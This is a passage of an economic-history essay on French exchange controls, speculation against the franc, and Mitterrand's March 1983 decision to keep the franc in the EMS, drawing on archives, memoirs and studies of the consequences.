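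Some of the selling had little to do with French policy. *Treasury And Federal Reserve Foreign Exchange Operations* (Cross, 1983) describes a major speculative attack on exchange rates within the EMS between February and April 1983. The Belgian governor, Jean Godeaux, told a meeting of central-bank governors on 8 March that the previous day had been extremely heavy for the Belgian franc, according to the minutes (ECB, 1983). Speculators who expected the mark to rise could profit by selling any of the weaker currencies.

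### The speculator's sum

According to Galy, markets often expected realignments of 7 or 8 per cent during the first five years of the EMS. In March 1983 ministers were again discussing a change of about 8 per cent between the franc and the mark, as the New Zealand newspaper *Press* reported in *France in currency row* (1983).

If everyone is certain that the mark will cost 8 per cent more francs within a month, francs have to pay about 8 per cent more than marks for that month. Compounded over twelve months, this comes to:

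*1.08¹² − 1 = 1.52, or about 150 per cent a year*

If the chances of a devaluation are even, the expected loss is 4 per cent:

*1.04¹² − 1 = 0.60, or about 60 per cent a year*

These figures assume that the market rate moves as far as the central rate, which it need not do. Before a devaluation the franc is usually at the floor of its band. Afterwards it may trade at the top of the new band, and the two bands may lie close together or overlap. With an 8 per cent change in the central rate, the mark's price in francs has to rise by at least:

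*(1.08 × 0.9775) ÷ 1.0225 − 1 = 3.2 per cent*

Even this minimum requires an interest rate of about 47 per cent a year if the devaluation is certain to happen within the month. With a change of 4.5 per cent or less, the bands would overlap and the market rate would not have to move. Galy therefore recommended small realignments, so that speculators would have no certain profit. The three French realignments of 1981 to 1983 changed the price of the mark by between 8 and 11 per cent, so anyone who sold francs in time was sure to gain.

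French interest rates were far below these levels. Three days after Mitterrand's election, *Moves on franc?* (*Press*, 1981) reported that the Banque de France was preparing to raise its basic rate from 13.5 to 16 per cent. That would raise the monthly return on francs from about 1.1 to 1.2 per cent. Even when the discount rate reached a record 18 per cent that May, francs earned only 1.4 per cent a month.

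Consider a speculator who could borrow francs at 18 per cent and lend marks at 12 per cent, the second figure being illustrative. If nothing happens, a month's speculation costs him about 0.44 per cent in interest. He profits on average whenever:

*chance of devaluation × gain from devaluation > 0.44 per cent*

If a speculator expects to gain 8 per cent from a devaluation, a one-in-eighteen chance of it is enough to justify the bet. If he expects only the minimum gain of 3.2 per cent, he needs a chance of about one in seven. He also risks losing about 2.3 per cent if the franc recovers to the centre of its band, but with French inflation so far above German inflation, few people had reason to expect that. Traders call this a one-way bet, because the speculator can gain far more than he is likely to lose.

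The Banque de France could have made the bet unattractive by raising French interest rates to 60 per cent or more, but French firms could not have paid such rates for long. Exchange controls could make speculators pay them while French firms kept borrowing at 15 or 18 per cent.

### The controls of 1981 to 1983

A 1966 law made financial dealings with other countries free in principle but allowed ministers to restore restrictions by decree, without going to parliament. They did so after the strikes and protests of May 1968, relaxed the rules in the early 1970s, and made them stricter than ever after May 1981. All payments abroad had to pass through authorised banks, which checked each customer's reason for buying foreign currency.

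According to Drumetz's *France's experience of exchange controls and liberalisation*, the rules were tightest in March 1983. The table combines her account with those of Galy and Wyplosz.

| Transaction | Rule for French residents |
|---|---|
| Keeping money in a foreign bank | Forbidden, except for authorised banks and insurers |
| Buying foreign shares or bonds | Allowed from 1981 only with currency from a separate market |
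| Travelling abroad | From March 1983, 2,000 francs per person a year and no use of credit cards |
| Converting export receipts | Within a month at most, and at times as soon as the goods left France |
| Buying currency forward for imports | Limited to between one and six months ahead, then forbidden in March 1983 |
| Lending francs to non-residents | Forbidden |

Buyers of foreign shares and bonds used a separate market, known as the *devise-titre*, where they could get foreign currency only from other residents who were selling foreign securities. If demand rose, buyers paid a premium over the official exchange rate, and the Banque de France lost no reserves.

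The travel limit was the most widely noticed rule. Travellers had to buy a booklet in which banks recorded the currency they took out, and the 2,000-franc limit was worth only about 270 dollars. Galy cites an internal Banque de France study by Voisin, who estimated how French spending on foreign travel had responded to incomes and prices between 1970 and 1982. He then predicted what people would have spent in 1983 without the new limit. Actual spending was about 13 per cent lower. Voisin's method assumes that the statistics recorded all the money travellers took out. It also assumes that the rules had not changed before 1983, but Galy points out that they had.

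French importers found a legal way around the limits on forward cover. They agreed to pay in francs, which shifted the risk of devaluation to their foreign suppliers. The suppliers could protect themselves on the eurofranc market, where French rules did not apply, and add the cost to their prices. Galy finds that the share of French imports priced in francs rose from an average of 33.4 per cent in 1972–1981 to 38.3 per cent in 1982–1984. Because importers could still get protection against devaluation by paying higher prices, he thinks the controls worked less by rationing foreign currency than by taxing those who wanted it.

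The controls burdened large companies less than small ones. Wyplosz writes that firms with big operations abroad easily escaped them, and that Renault and Peugeot both set up financial subsidiaries in Geneva in the early 1980s. Renault had belonged to the state since 1945, so public ownership did not ensure that a company kept its money in France. According to Drumetz, big banks and companies also obtained exemptions by arguing that the controls put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors, while small ones had to follow the normal rules.

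### Two interest rates for the franc

Without controls, a franc would earn nearly the same interest in London as in Paris. If a one-month loan paid 15 per cent in Paris and 60 per cent in London, French banks would lend their francs in London until the rates met. The ban on lending to non-residents prevented this. Speculators in London had to borrow from the few people who already held francs there, and these lenders wanted compensation for the expected devaluation. The Banque de France could hold the Paris rate at a level French firms could afford.

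The gap between eurofranc and Paris interest rates depended on the length of the loan as well as on the expected devaluation. To offset a certain 8 per cent loss within a month, lenders would need a one-month eurofranc rate of about 150 per cent a year, 135 points above a Paris rate of 15 per cent. On a three-month loan, the same loss would require only about 36 per cent a year, some 20 points above the Paris rate. On a three-day loan over the weekend of a devaluation, it would require more than 970 per cent a year even without compounding. The most extreme eurofranc rates therefore come from very short loans and do not necessarily mean that lenders expected an unusually large devaluation.

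Wyplosz compares three-month interest rates on francs in Paris and London and finds that large gaps opened when the franc was under pressure and could last for months. This is strong evidence that the ban worked, because banks that could lend freely would have closed the gaps quickly. It also shows that the controls did not reassure lenders of francs in London, who kept asking for much higher interest.

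Galy tested how well eurofranc and domestic French interest rates predicted changes in the franc's value, comparing one-month rates on francs and on the ECU between May 1981 and October 1984. If lenders are fully compensated for expected losses, each extra percentage point of annual interest on francs should go with about one point of annual depreciation. He estimated 1.03 points of depreciation for eurofranc rates, almost exactly as expected, but −1.59 for domestic rates, which has the wrong sign.

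Both estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 0.51 and 1.30, and the eurofranc rate explained only 9 per cent of the variation in the exchange rate. But the estimates support the view that lenders in London charged for the risk of devaluation while lenders in Paris did not. The gap between the two rates may also have reflected political risk, the chance that a government will impose new controls while someone's money is in the country. In *Imposing exchange controls to dampen currency speculation*, Cody (1989) examined this risk for the franc between 1976 and 1984.

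The controls let France keep its interest rates well below those in the eurofranc market during a crisis, but over longer periods French rates still followed German ones. Galy found that German short-term rates helped to predict French rates after the EMS began, though they had not done so between 1973 and early 1979.

### Whether the controls worked

It is hard to measure how much money the controls kept in France, because nobody can observe what people would have done without them. Galy notes that France had had some form of control since 1969 and usually tightened it together with other policies, so he could not isolate its effect. He instead compared fifteen industrial economies, six of which had no controls. The table gives his figures for five EMS members between 1981 and 1984. Higher numbers mean larger swings from quarter to quarter.

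| Country | Controls | Exchange rate against EMS currencies | Short-term capital flows, per cent of trade |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| France | Yes | 1.29 | 4.90 |
| Italy | Yes | 1.10 | 4.14 |
| Denmark | Yes | 0.70 | 3.55 |
| West Germany | No | 0.80 | 4.25 |
| Netherlands | No | 1.00 | 2.54 |

Of the five countries, France had some of the strictest controls and the largest swings, so Galy concludes that the controls had limited effect. But France also had high inflation and a large deficit, so its swings might have been larger without the controls. Denmark complicates the comparison too, since it had controls and the steadiest exchange rate. Quarterly data also miss money that leaves and returns within a few weeks.

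Eichengreen and colleagues used a much larger sample of twenty-two countries over twenty-five years. To capture attacks that central banks defeated as well as those that ended in devaluation, they built an index of pressure from monthly changes in exchange rates, interest rates and reserves, all measured relative to Germany. They counted a crisis when the index rose more than two standard deviations above its average, then checked whether the country had controls at the time.

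Crises occurred in 171 of the 516 periods with controls (33 per cent) and in 21 of the 186 periods without them (11 per cent). Controls did not prevent crises, but the comparison does not show that controls caused them, because governments with weak currencies are more likely to impose controls.

Eichengreen and colleagues also found that countries with controls had faster growth of money and credit, higher inflation and larger trade deficits, yet kept their exchange rates fixed for a time. During crises, money grew 1.9 per cent a year faster in countries with controls than in Germany, and 6.6 per cent slower than in Germany in countries without them. They conclude that controls let governments pursue expansionary policies for longer before they had to give up the fixed exchange rate. They could record only whether a country had controls, not how strict these were, so their results provide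 little evidence about the particular measures France took in 1981 or 1983.

Ewenczyk and Davanne (1989), in *Mouvements de capitaux et crises de change au début des années quatre-vingt*, used the Banque de France's balance-of-payments statistics for 1981 to 1986 to measure France's external deficits and the capital movements, speculative and otherwise, that accompanied them. They found that exchange controls contained very unfavourable market expectations by placing real constraints on the most speculative flows, but did not prevent the devaluations that France needed because its external accounts had deteriorated so badly.

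Drumetz agrees that controls can only delay an unavoidable change in the exchange rate. Galy reaches much the same conclusion from inside the Banque de France, which helped to run the controls. He thinks France preserved some monetary independence after 1979 mainly by realigning the franc, and that controls only postponed each realignment. Central banks found similar limits when they bought and sold currencies. The Bank of England, in *International financial developments* (1983), cites an April 1983 report which found that such intervention could influence exchange rates in the short run but could not hold a rate inconsistent with fundamental economic trends.

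The evidence therefore suggests that controls gave France time but did not remove the expectation of devaluation. For months at a time, French firms could borrow at rates far below what speculators paid in London, and ministers could negotiate a realignment before the reserves ran out. Wyplosz goes further and argues that the fixed exchange rate could not have survived without controls, because French inflation was so far above German inflation.

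The delay also did harm, because the franc became more overvalued the longer the controls held it at its old rate. Even perfect controls on capital would not have closed the trade deficit. If all savers had kept their money in France and all exporters had converted their receipts on time, importers would still have needed more foreign currency than exporters earned, and France would have had to borrow the difference or take it from its reserves.

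## March 1983 and the decision to stay in the EMS

France borrowed 90 billion francs abroad in 1982, about 13 billion dollars at the exchange rate then. The June austerity measures had not steadied the franc, as CVCE (2013), a Luxembourg research centre on European integration, points out, and the external deficit kept growing. That winter Mitterrand's economic advisers began to warn him that foreign lenders might soon attach conditions to further loans.

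### Warnings about debt and the IMF

The argument began over the budget on 3 December 1982, when Alain Boublil, who still wanted to expand the economy, wrote that nothing prevented France from letting its budget deficit rise from 3 to 4 per cent of national output over two years. Élisabeth Guigou objected that this would cause France's "cardiac arrest" within six months, because the external deficit would explode. Eloire and Dallery found the exchange in the Élysée archives. Guigou had worked for Delors at the finance ministry before joining the president's staff in 1982, according to CVCE.

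A week later François-Xavier Stasse wrote that if France expanded its economy alone while it waited for the rest of the world to recover, it would have to turn to the International Monetary Fund (IMF) within eighteen months. The IMF lends foreign currency to governments that run short of it and usually asks for spending cuts in return, as it did with Britain in 1976. On 13 December another adviser, Christian Sautter, called leaving the EMS the worst solution. He thought it would worsen the deficit and lead to a depression imposed by the IMF.

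On 7 January 1983 Guigou reported that France's foreign-exchange reserves at the end of December were entirely borrowed. She presumably meant only the currency, since the Banque de France owned a large stock of gold. On 24 January she put net foreign debt for 1982 at between 9 and 12 billion dollars.

Borrowed reserves can support a currency as well as any others, but they have to be repaid. Suppose a state-owned company borrows 1 billion dollars from foreign banks and sells the dollars to the Banque de France for francs. France's reserves and its foreign debt both rise by 1 billion dollars. If the Banque de France then sells the dollars to people who want to exchange their francs, the reserves are gone but the debt remains. France can repeat the operation only while foreign banks are willing to lend.

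Guigou thought that France was close to that limit. According to *Les mondes de François Mitterrand* (Védrine, 1996), she told Mitterrand on 21 February that the country had used up its ability to borrow abroad without conditions. If the franc left the EMS, she wrote, France would have to ask the European Community or the IMF for loans before the end of the year, and would get them only by accepting a recovery plan drawn up by others. Hubert Védrine, then Mitterrand's diplomatic adviser, took the quotation from a journalists' history of the presidency, but it agrees closely with the January notes in the archives.

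Guigou, Stasse and Sautter all wanted to keep the franc in the EMS, and the threat of IMF intervention helped their case. Their estimates of how long France had left ranged from six to eighteen months. But people outside their circle were worried too. Drawing on the archives of the British and German governments and the Bundesbank, Warlouzet concludes in *The spectre of the 1983 French financial crisis* that fear of a financial crisis and IMF intervention brought about the change of policy in March 1983.

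### Floating or austerity

The president also took advice from a group that became known as the "evening visitors". Eloire and Dallery list four ministers among them: Laurent Fabius, Pierre Bérégovoy, Jean-Pierre Chevènement and Gaston Defferre. The group also included Boublil and two other Élysée staff members. Its two members from outside government were Jean Riboud, who ran the oil-services company Schlumberger, and Jean-Jacques Servan-Schreiber, who had founded a state-backed computing centre.

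Advocates of the "other policy" wanted to float the franc and support industry. If the franc floated, the Banque de France would no longer have to spend reserves or keep interest rates high to defend it, and French firms could borrow more cheaply to re-equip. The policy's first aim was to rebuild French production, so it was not quite a return to the expansion of 1981.

*The price of Mitterrand* (White, 1983), an article in the British weekly *The Spectator*, described a version that also included tariff barriers. White thought it would spare France a fourth devaluation and the cost of trying to delay one, but the franc would plummet and essential imports would become much more expensive.

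Delors, Mauroy and most of the economic advisers wanted to stay in the EMS and reduce demand at home. In a note of 3 March, Stasse argued that floating the franc would leave the government with less freedom, because a falling franc would automatically worsen the trade balance and raise prices. France would need more foreign currency to buy the same imports, at a time when it had none of its own. It would then have to cut demand anyway or find new lenders.

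Sautter's objection concerned the debt. He wrote in January that the franc would fall by about 10 per cent if it left the EMS at that moment, and that foreign debts would become heavier as a result. Take Guigou's upper figure of 12 billion dollars and an exchange rate of 7 francs to the dollar. If the franc loses 10 per cent of its value, a dollar costs about 7.78 francs:

*before: 12 billion dollars × 7.00 = 84 billion francs*

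*after: 12 billion dollars × 7.78 = 93 billion francs*

The franc's fall would add 9 billion francs to France's debt without any new borrowing, but a devaluation inside the EMS would have the same effect. The debt was therefore an argument against floating only if a floating franc would fall further than a devalued one. Sautter and his colleagues expected that it would, because the Banque de France had so few reserves to slow the fall.

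Some advisers had changed sides by early 1983. In May 1982, Jacques Attali had been ready to float the franc if West Germany refused a large realignment. Eloire and Dallery find that Stasse, Guigou and Sautter gradually won over both him and Jean-Louis Bianco, the Élysée's secretary general. Bianco summed up Guigou's argument by saying that leaving the EMS "would put us in the IMF".

Mitterrand remained undecided. According to Attali's diary, he said in February that he was torn between building Europe and social justice, and that the EMS was necessary for the first but limited what he could do about the second. Attali published this account ten years later, and nobody can check it. A handwritten document in the Élysée archives, which is firmer evidence, shows that on 25 February Mitterrand asked Stasse for the statement Giscard d'Estaing had used to justify taking France out of the Snake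 in January 1974. He seems to have been looking for a precedent that the conservative opposition would find hard to attack.

### From the municipal elections to Brussels

On Sunday 6 March 1983 the left lost the first round of the French municipal elections. The same day Helmut Kohl, who had replaced Schmidt as West German chancellor the previous October, won a general election. The mark rose sharply and the franc fell.

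On Monday morning the Banque de France stopped buying francs within the band, according to the April minutes of the Comité des gouverneurs des banques centrales (1983), the committee of the Community's central-bank governors. Until then, the bank had spent its own reserves to support the franc before the currency reached the floor. At the floor, the Bundesbank had to buy francs too.

Speculators soon had to pay eurofranc rates described in the minutes as exceptional. Other governments with weak currencies imposed more of the cost on domestic borrowers. Belgium raised its discount rate from 11.5 to 14 per cent on 8 March, and Danish money-market rates rose from 15.5 to 25 per cent. Italy squeezed its banks and let the lira fall within its wider band, so that speculators had less to gain when the devaluation came.

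Even so, the defence was costly. The central banks that exchanged information through the committee, including those of the United States and Japan, sold 5.3 billion dollars in March and bought back 1.5 billion. Their net sales were therefore 3.8 billion, up from 1.2 billion in February. The three largest sellers in March were the central banks of France, Italy and Ireland.

On 8 March, between the two rounds of voting, an adviser set out in detail how France could leave the EMS. The paper, which survives among Guigou's files, shows that the Élysée was treating departure as a practical possibility.

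The left did badly again in the second round on 13 March, and Mitterrand began a week of intensive consultations. According to *Changement d'opinion sur l'intégration européenne* (Halas 2023), he wanted to leave the EMS, but Mauroy refused to carry out the policy. The constitution allowed Mitterrand to appoint another prime minister, but he needed one who believed in floating the franc and could manage the consequences, and he had fewer and fewer candidates.

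In the familiar account, Fabius changed his mind that week after Michel Camdessus, the director of the Treasury, told him how little foreign currency France had left and that interest rates would have to rise if the franc floated. This undermined the main promise of the evening visitors. With so few reserves, the Banque de France could slow the franc's fall only by raising interest rates to make francs more attractive to hold, which would raise borrowing costs for the firms the policy was supposed to help. Fabius was the budget minister and close to Mitterrand, so he was hard to dismiss as one of Delors's allies.

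The story of the briefing comes from people who took part in the events or supported one side. Camdessus also chaired the Community's Monetary Committee, where officials prepared realignments, so he had a professional interest in the EMS as well as the best figures. The summary of CVCE's *Interview with Michel Camdessus* (2015) attributes Mitterrand's decision to stay to Delors's advice. That explanation is compatible with the story of the briefing, because the Treasury reported to Delors as minister.

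Agreement between memoirs is weaker evidence here than it seems. Védrine refers readers to Attali's diary and to the journalists Pierre Favier and Michel Martin-Rolland for the details of these consultations. The journalists' history of the presidency, *La Décennie Mitterrand*, appeared in 1990 and drew on many interviews. The historian Matthieu Tracol has observed that participants later cited the book to support their own recollections, even where it was wrong. Two former ministers who tell the same story may therefore both have taken it from the book.

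Memoirs also contain ordinary errors. Védrine says the government meant to bring inflation down to 10 per cent in 1983, but the June 1982 plan set that target for 1982.

### The bargain with West Germany

Védrine believes that Mitterrand weighed the two options for four days, which he considers short for such a serious decision. After that, he says, Mitterrand displayed a "tactical indecision" to get as much as possible from the Germans. In May 1983, well before Védrine's memoir, White had already written that the president deliberately seemed undecided until the last moment, no doubt to frighten his European partners.

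West Germany had reason to fear a French exit from the EMS. A floating franc might fall a long way and hurt the German exporters whom Schmidt had wanted the EMS to protect. A negotiated revaluation of the mark would also hurt them, but by a known amount, and Kohl's government could ask for something in return.

The Bundesbank eased the pressure a little on 17 March by cutting its discount rate from 5 to 4 per cent. The cut probably also suited West Germany, whose economy had shrunk in 1982. Ministers then negotiated in Brussels, where the heads of government were due to meet on Monday 21 March.

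France and Germany had to agree how far the franc would fall against the mark, and how to divide the change between a French devaluation and a German revaluation. The division did not affect trade between the two countries. A German machine would have cost a French buyer the same if the franc had gone down by 7.6 per cent and the mark had stayed where it was. But each government had to defend its own figure at home, and a devaluation of 2.5 per cent was much easier for a French minister to announce than one of 7.6 per cent.

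The French were not sure that the Germans would agree to a large enough change in exchange rates. Renaud de la Genière, governor of the Banque de France and chairman of the governors' committee, told his colleagues in April that the French had proposed wider bands during the talks. These would have let the franc fall further without a larger change in its central rate. Karl Otto Pöhl, president of the Bundesbank, opposed the idea in Brussels. De la Genière said that once ministers had agreed on the total change, everyone conveniently forgot the proposal.

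The central rates of all seven currencies in the mechanism changed. The table lists the changes, taken from the minutes of the Comité des gouverneurs des banques centrales, and its last column shows the resulting change in each currency's price in French francs.

| Currency | Change in central rate, per cent | Price in French francs, per cent |
|---|---:|---:|
| German mark | +5.5 | +8.2 |
| Dutch guilder | +3.5 | +6.2 |
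| Danish krone | +2.5 | +5.1 |
| Belgian franc | +1.5 | +4.1 |
| French franc | −2.5 | n/a |
| Italian lira | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| Irish pound | −3.5 | −1.0 |

During the talks, someone suggested that all the currencies at the bottom of the band should fall equally against the mark. Denmark, whose currency was also weak that March, refused. Its government had abolished wage indexation the previous autumn and limited pay rises to 4 per cent a year, and long-term interest rates had since dropped from 21 to 14.5 per cent. A large devaluation would have raised import prices and put this progress at risk. Because it had already tackled inflation, Denmark could turn down a devaluation that France needed.

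When the new rates took effect, the franc jumped from the bottom of its old band to the top of the new one, as speculators bought back the francs they had sold. The market price of a mark therefore rose by only about 3.4 per cent between those two limits, while the central rate rose by 8.2 per cent. Pöhl was pleased that speculators had earned so little. De la Genière was more cautious, because some of them had also collected the enormous interest on eurofrancs.

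The dollar rose by 6 per cent against the franc over the month, which raised the franc cost of France's dollar debts even though the country stayed in the EMS. The increase was more than half of what Sautter had feared if France left.

De la Genière welcomed the pressure the EMS had put on his own government. Three weeks after the crisis, he told the other countries' governors in confidence that the system acted as a real brake on diverging policies and was "a very useful constraint". He even thought the "psychodramas" of realignment made governments a little wiser.

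### The plan of 25 March and the European loan

In return for West Germany's help, France promised to restore its balance of payments within two years. Mitterrand explained the decision on television on Wednesday 23 March. He said he did not want to isolate France from the European Community, and that he meant to fight unemployment, inflation and the external deficit. Mauroy remained prime minister.

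On Friday 25 March Delors presented ten measures to reduce demand by 65 billion francs in 1983, or 2 per cent of national output. They targeted both household consumption and state spending. According to Eloire and Dallery, the official programme had three parts: reducing payments in foreign currency, consuming less and saving more. The new limit on travel spending belonged to the first. The government also made better-off taxpayers lend it money and imposed a 1 per cent levy on taxable income to fund social security.

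The plan aimed to withdraw 2 per cent of output from the economy in one year, more than the 1.7 per cent that Fonteneau and Gubian estimate the Socialists had added with their two-year stimulus. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but they give an idea of how abrupt the change was for French households.

The president's staff wanted to distinguish the plan from British conservatism. That month Guigou drew up two columns, headed "Thatcher" and "Us". In the first she wrote that Margaret Thatcher's government had reduced purchasing power, set no limit to unemployment and put pressure on employees alone. In the second she wrote that the French government would protect small incomes, keep lower unemployment among its objectives and ask for sacrifices from capital as well as labour. A compulsory loan from the better-off fitted the second column quite well, but cuts in demand of this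 size fitted it less well because they were bound to eliminate jobs.

Parliament had little time to examine the measures. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1983) for 11 April records that the government declared its financial bill urgent. It was an enabling bill, which would let ministers issue by decree measures that normally need a law. The same record lists Delors under his new title, minister of economy, finance and budget. He had taken over the budget from Fabius, so the minister who had to defend the franc now also controlled public spending.

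France soon needed more foreign money, and by late May it had received what White calls a "massive" loan from the European Community, which in his view seemed to commit it to good behaviour. In February Guigou had warned that leaving the EMS would force France to ask the Community or the IMF for a conditional loan. France stayed in the EMS and had to borrow from the Community anyway, but it borrowed from governments that had just agreed to its new exchange rate, and on the basis of a plan that French ministers had written themselves. It avoided having to negotiate with the IMF after its currency had collapsed.

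The loan left France in a weak position to lecture its allies. When Mitterrand attacked high American interest rates that May and called for a new Bretton Woods conference to reform the world's monetary system, the left-wing newspaper *Libération* remarked that "to pound the table one needs a fist".

Many Socialists did not consider the matter settled. White reported that they had been the first to attack the plan, inside and outside parliament, and that members of the president's entourage still wanted to leave the EMS and raise tariffs. Eloire and Dallery write that Mitterrand's decision of 21 March was never called into question again. This is true of government policy, but two months later people in Paris could not yet be sure the decision would hold.

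### Why Mitterrand stayed

Halas argues that Mitterrand at first firmly intended to leave the EMS and gave up the plan because circumstances changed. Halas rejects both the critics' charge that Mitterrand dithered for more than a week during a currency crisis and the admirers' praise of him for putting Europe first.

Some of those circumstances were already present when the crisis began. Mitterrand was uneasy with economic questions, his administration was deeply divided, and the French economy was doing badly compared with its main trading partners. Halas then identifies three changes during the crisis. Mauroy refused to take the franc out of the EMS, the balance between the rival groups shifted, and West Germany proved willing to help. He argues that Mitterrand could not have decided before 21 March, because only then were all these circumstances present.

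The exit paper of 8 March and the request for Giscard's statement support Halas's account of Mitterrand's initial position, because a president committed to the EMS on principle would have had little use for either. They are harder to reconcile with the view that he was only bluffing to get better terms, since he asked for Giscard's statement nine days before the elections that set off the final run on the franc.

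Lionel Jospin, who led the Socialist Party at the time, gave more weight to Europe. He told Favier in 1988 that Mitterrand was guided by a feeling that leaving the EMS would be a desperate gamble, with no guarantee of better trade figures, and by an ambition to conduct a great European policy. Jospin said Mitterrand's later actions helped explain his choice in March 1983. Védrine agrees, and argues that Mitterrand could not have led the Community's revival after 1984 without first accepting austerity.

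This may well be right about the consequences, but it is weak evidence of Mitterrand's motive. After giving up so much to stay in the EMS, he had every reason to make the most of Europe, whatever his original motive. Jospin also recalled that Mitterrand felt he was making an extremely painful concession to a reality that others had imposed.

Chevènement, who had wanted to float the franc, gave a more political explanation in 1989. He thought Mitterrand had fallen back on the "conformist option" because he believed the left would lose power for good if the alternative failed. Chevènement also blamed his own side, saying that he, Riboud, Fabius and Bérégovoy had never worked out that alternative in enough detail. This fits Halas's account, in which Mitterrand wanted to leave the EMS but could not find a government with a convincing plan for doing so.

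Halas and Védrine disagree about the last few days. Védrine thinks Mitterrand had made up his mind before the Brussels talks and was pretending to hesitate, while Halas thinks every outcome remained possible. The governors' minutes give Halas some support, because they show that the French went into the talks without knowing whether they would get a large enough realignment. But their fallback proposal, wider bands, would have kept France in the EMS. By then the French negotiators, at least, were looking for terms on which they could stay.

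## What staying in the EMS cost and what leaving might have cost

France's trade recovered quickly after the Brussels agreement, but its labour market did not. The trade deficit reached a record in 1982 at current prices, but Eloire and Dallery find that trade was almost back in balance in 1983. Unemployment stayed at about 9 per cent or higher for the rest of the decade. It is hard to say how much the EMS contributed to either result, because the government cut demand at home just as foreign economies began to grow again and the earlier devaluations began to take effect.

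### Why the trade deficit shrank in 1983

The table gives Eloire and Dallery's figures for the two years after the expansion. As before, they exclude price effects.

| Change on previous year, per cent | 1983 | 1984 |
|---|---:|---:|
| **France:** GDP | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Imports | −2.7 | 3.4 |
| Exports | 4.7 | 6.8 |
| **West Germany:** GDP | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Imports | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Exports | −0.5 | 8.9 |
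| **United States:** GDP | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| Imports | 12.6 | 24.3 |
| Exports | −2.6 | 8.2 |

France was out of step with its partners again, this time because it was growing more slowly. Eloire and Dallery overstate the contrast because they give the growth rates of 1984 as those of 1983. In 1983, France grew only 0.4 percentage points less than West Germany.

If imports and exports are each worth a fifth of output, as in the earlier example for 1982, the trade balance improved in 1983 by:

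*0.20 × (4.7 + 2.7) = 1.5 per cent of output*

Almost two thirds of this came from higher exports and the rest from lower imports, so foreign recovery seems to have done more than austerity. But French imports had risen by 3.6 per cent in 1982. If they had risen as fast again in 1983, the improvement would have been only:

*0.20 × (4.7 − 3.6) = 0.2 per cent of output*

Most of the recovery, compared with what would have happened under continued expansion, came from the fall in imports. Austerity was probably the main reason imports fell, though the devaluations had also made foreign goods more expensive. Eloire and Dallery argue that the external constraint was already easing in 1983 and so cannot by itself justify the turn to austerity. But austerity was one of the reasons it eased, which weakens their argument.

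The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much austerity held back domestic spending. French output grew by 1.2 per cent in 1983, and trade added about 1.5 points, so domestic spending must have fallen by about 0.3 per cent of output. In 1982 it had risen by about 3.4 per cent. Much of this change came from the plan of June 1982, since the plan of March 1983 could affect only the later part of 1983.

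Foreign growth does not fully explain the rise in exports either. In 1982 French exports fell while West German exports grew, but in 1983 French exports grew by 4.7 per cent while West German and American exports fell. This change came 12 to 18 months after the devaluation of October 1981, about when French exporters could expect to benefit from it. One year's trade figures are weak evidence, because countries sell different goods to different customers, but they suggest the devaluations helped.

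Over the four years from 1981 to 1984, French output grew by 6.4 per cent, West German output by 4.5 per cent and American output by 12.9 per cent. France gained about 3.5 percentage points on West Germany during the expansion and lost about half that lead in the next two years.

### Low inflation and high unemployment

From 1983 French governments of both left and right pursued competitive disinflation. They kept the currency stable and tried to hold inflation below that of France's trading partners, so that French goods would gradually become cheaper by comparison. If French prices rise by 3 per cent a year and foreign prices by 5 per cent, French exporters gain a price advantage of about 2 per cent a year. At that rate a 10 per cent gain takes about five years, while a devaluation can produce it overnight.

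The policy did reduce inflation. *EMU and France* (Fournier, 1995) reports that it fell from almost 12 per cent in 1982 to under 3 per cent in 1991. According to de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry, France had largely finished reducing inflation by 1986 or 1987. The franc was realigned twice more, in 1986 and January 1987, and then held steady against the mark for more than five years. By 1991 French inflation was lower than German inflation, which had risen after reunification. Pierre Bérégovoy, who had been one of the evening visitors in favour of floating the franc, was in charge of exchange-rate policy for most of this period and remained fully committed to a stable franc.

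Italy, Spain and Sweden also tried to bring down inflation by fixing their exchange rates, but prices kept rising too fast, their currencies became overvalued, and investors eventually stopped believing the rates would hold. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry give several reasons why France did better. The devaluations of 1981 to 1983 had left the franc cheap enough for French exporters to stay profitable. The government held down wages in 1982 and 1983, then cut its structural deficit (the deficit after allowing for the state of the economy) from 3.2 per cent of GDP in 1982 to 0.7 per cent in 1987. France was also lucky that the European economy was recovering and that oil prices fell in 1986.

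Unemployment was the main cost of staying in the EMS. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry write that the French rate stayed above 9 per cent from 1983 to 1990, although they give a figure of 8.9 per cent for 1989. Figures from Fitoussi and Phelps (1986) show that other countries also had high unemployment.

| Unemployment, per cent | European Community | United States |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1980 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
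| 1981 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| 1982 | 9.3 | 9.7 |
| 1983 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| 1984 | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| 1985 | 11.2 | 7.2 |

Average unemployment in the Community rose every year, even after the American rate had begun to fall. The EMS cannot explain the whole European slump, because the average includes Britain, which was outside the exchange-rate mechanism. But most of the other countries in the average had tied their currencies to the mark, as France had, so the average cannot show that France would have had as much unemployment outside the EMS.

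Some economists had expected a fixed exchange rate to make disinflation less painful. If unions and employers believed that the government would never devalue again, they would agree to smaller wage rises at once, without unemployment forcing them to. Olivier Blanchard and Pierre-Alain Muet tested this idea with equations for French wage rises from 1970 to 1990, in a 1993 study that de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry summarise. If the EMS had changed expectations, wages after 1983 should have risen more slowly than the earlier pattern implied. After allowing for the government's wage policy of 1983 and 1984, Blanchard and Muet found no such change.

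France also seems to have lost more employment for each point of lower inflation than countries outside the exchange-rate mechanism. Economists call this measure the "sacrifice ratio". A country that reduces inflation by 8 points and has 2 points of extra unemployment for six years loses 12 point-years of employment, which gives a ratio of 1.5. Paul De Grauwe's rough comparison of 1989, which de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry cite, finds a high loss in France by this kind of measure. Such comparisons depend heavily on how much unemployment would have existed anyway.

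Workers bore most of the burden of staying in the EMS, while profits grew as a share of output. Factories closed and laid off staff faster after 1983. French manufacturing output fell from about 62 per cent of West Germany's in the early 1980s to 56 per cent of Germany's in 1992, although reunification explains some of the drop. French factories became almost as productive as German ones, perhaps partly because the weakest had closed.

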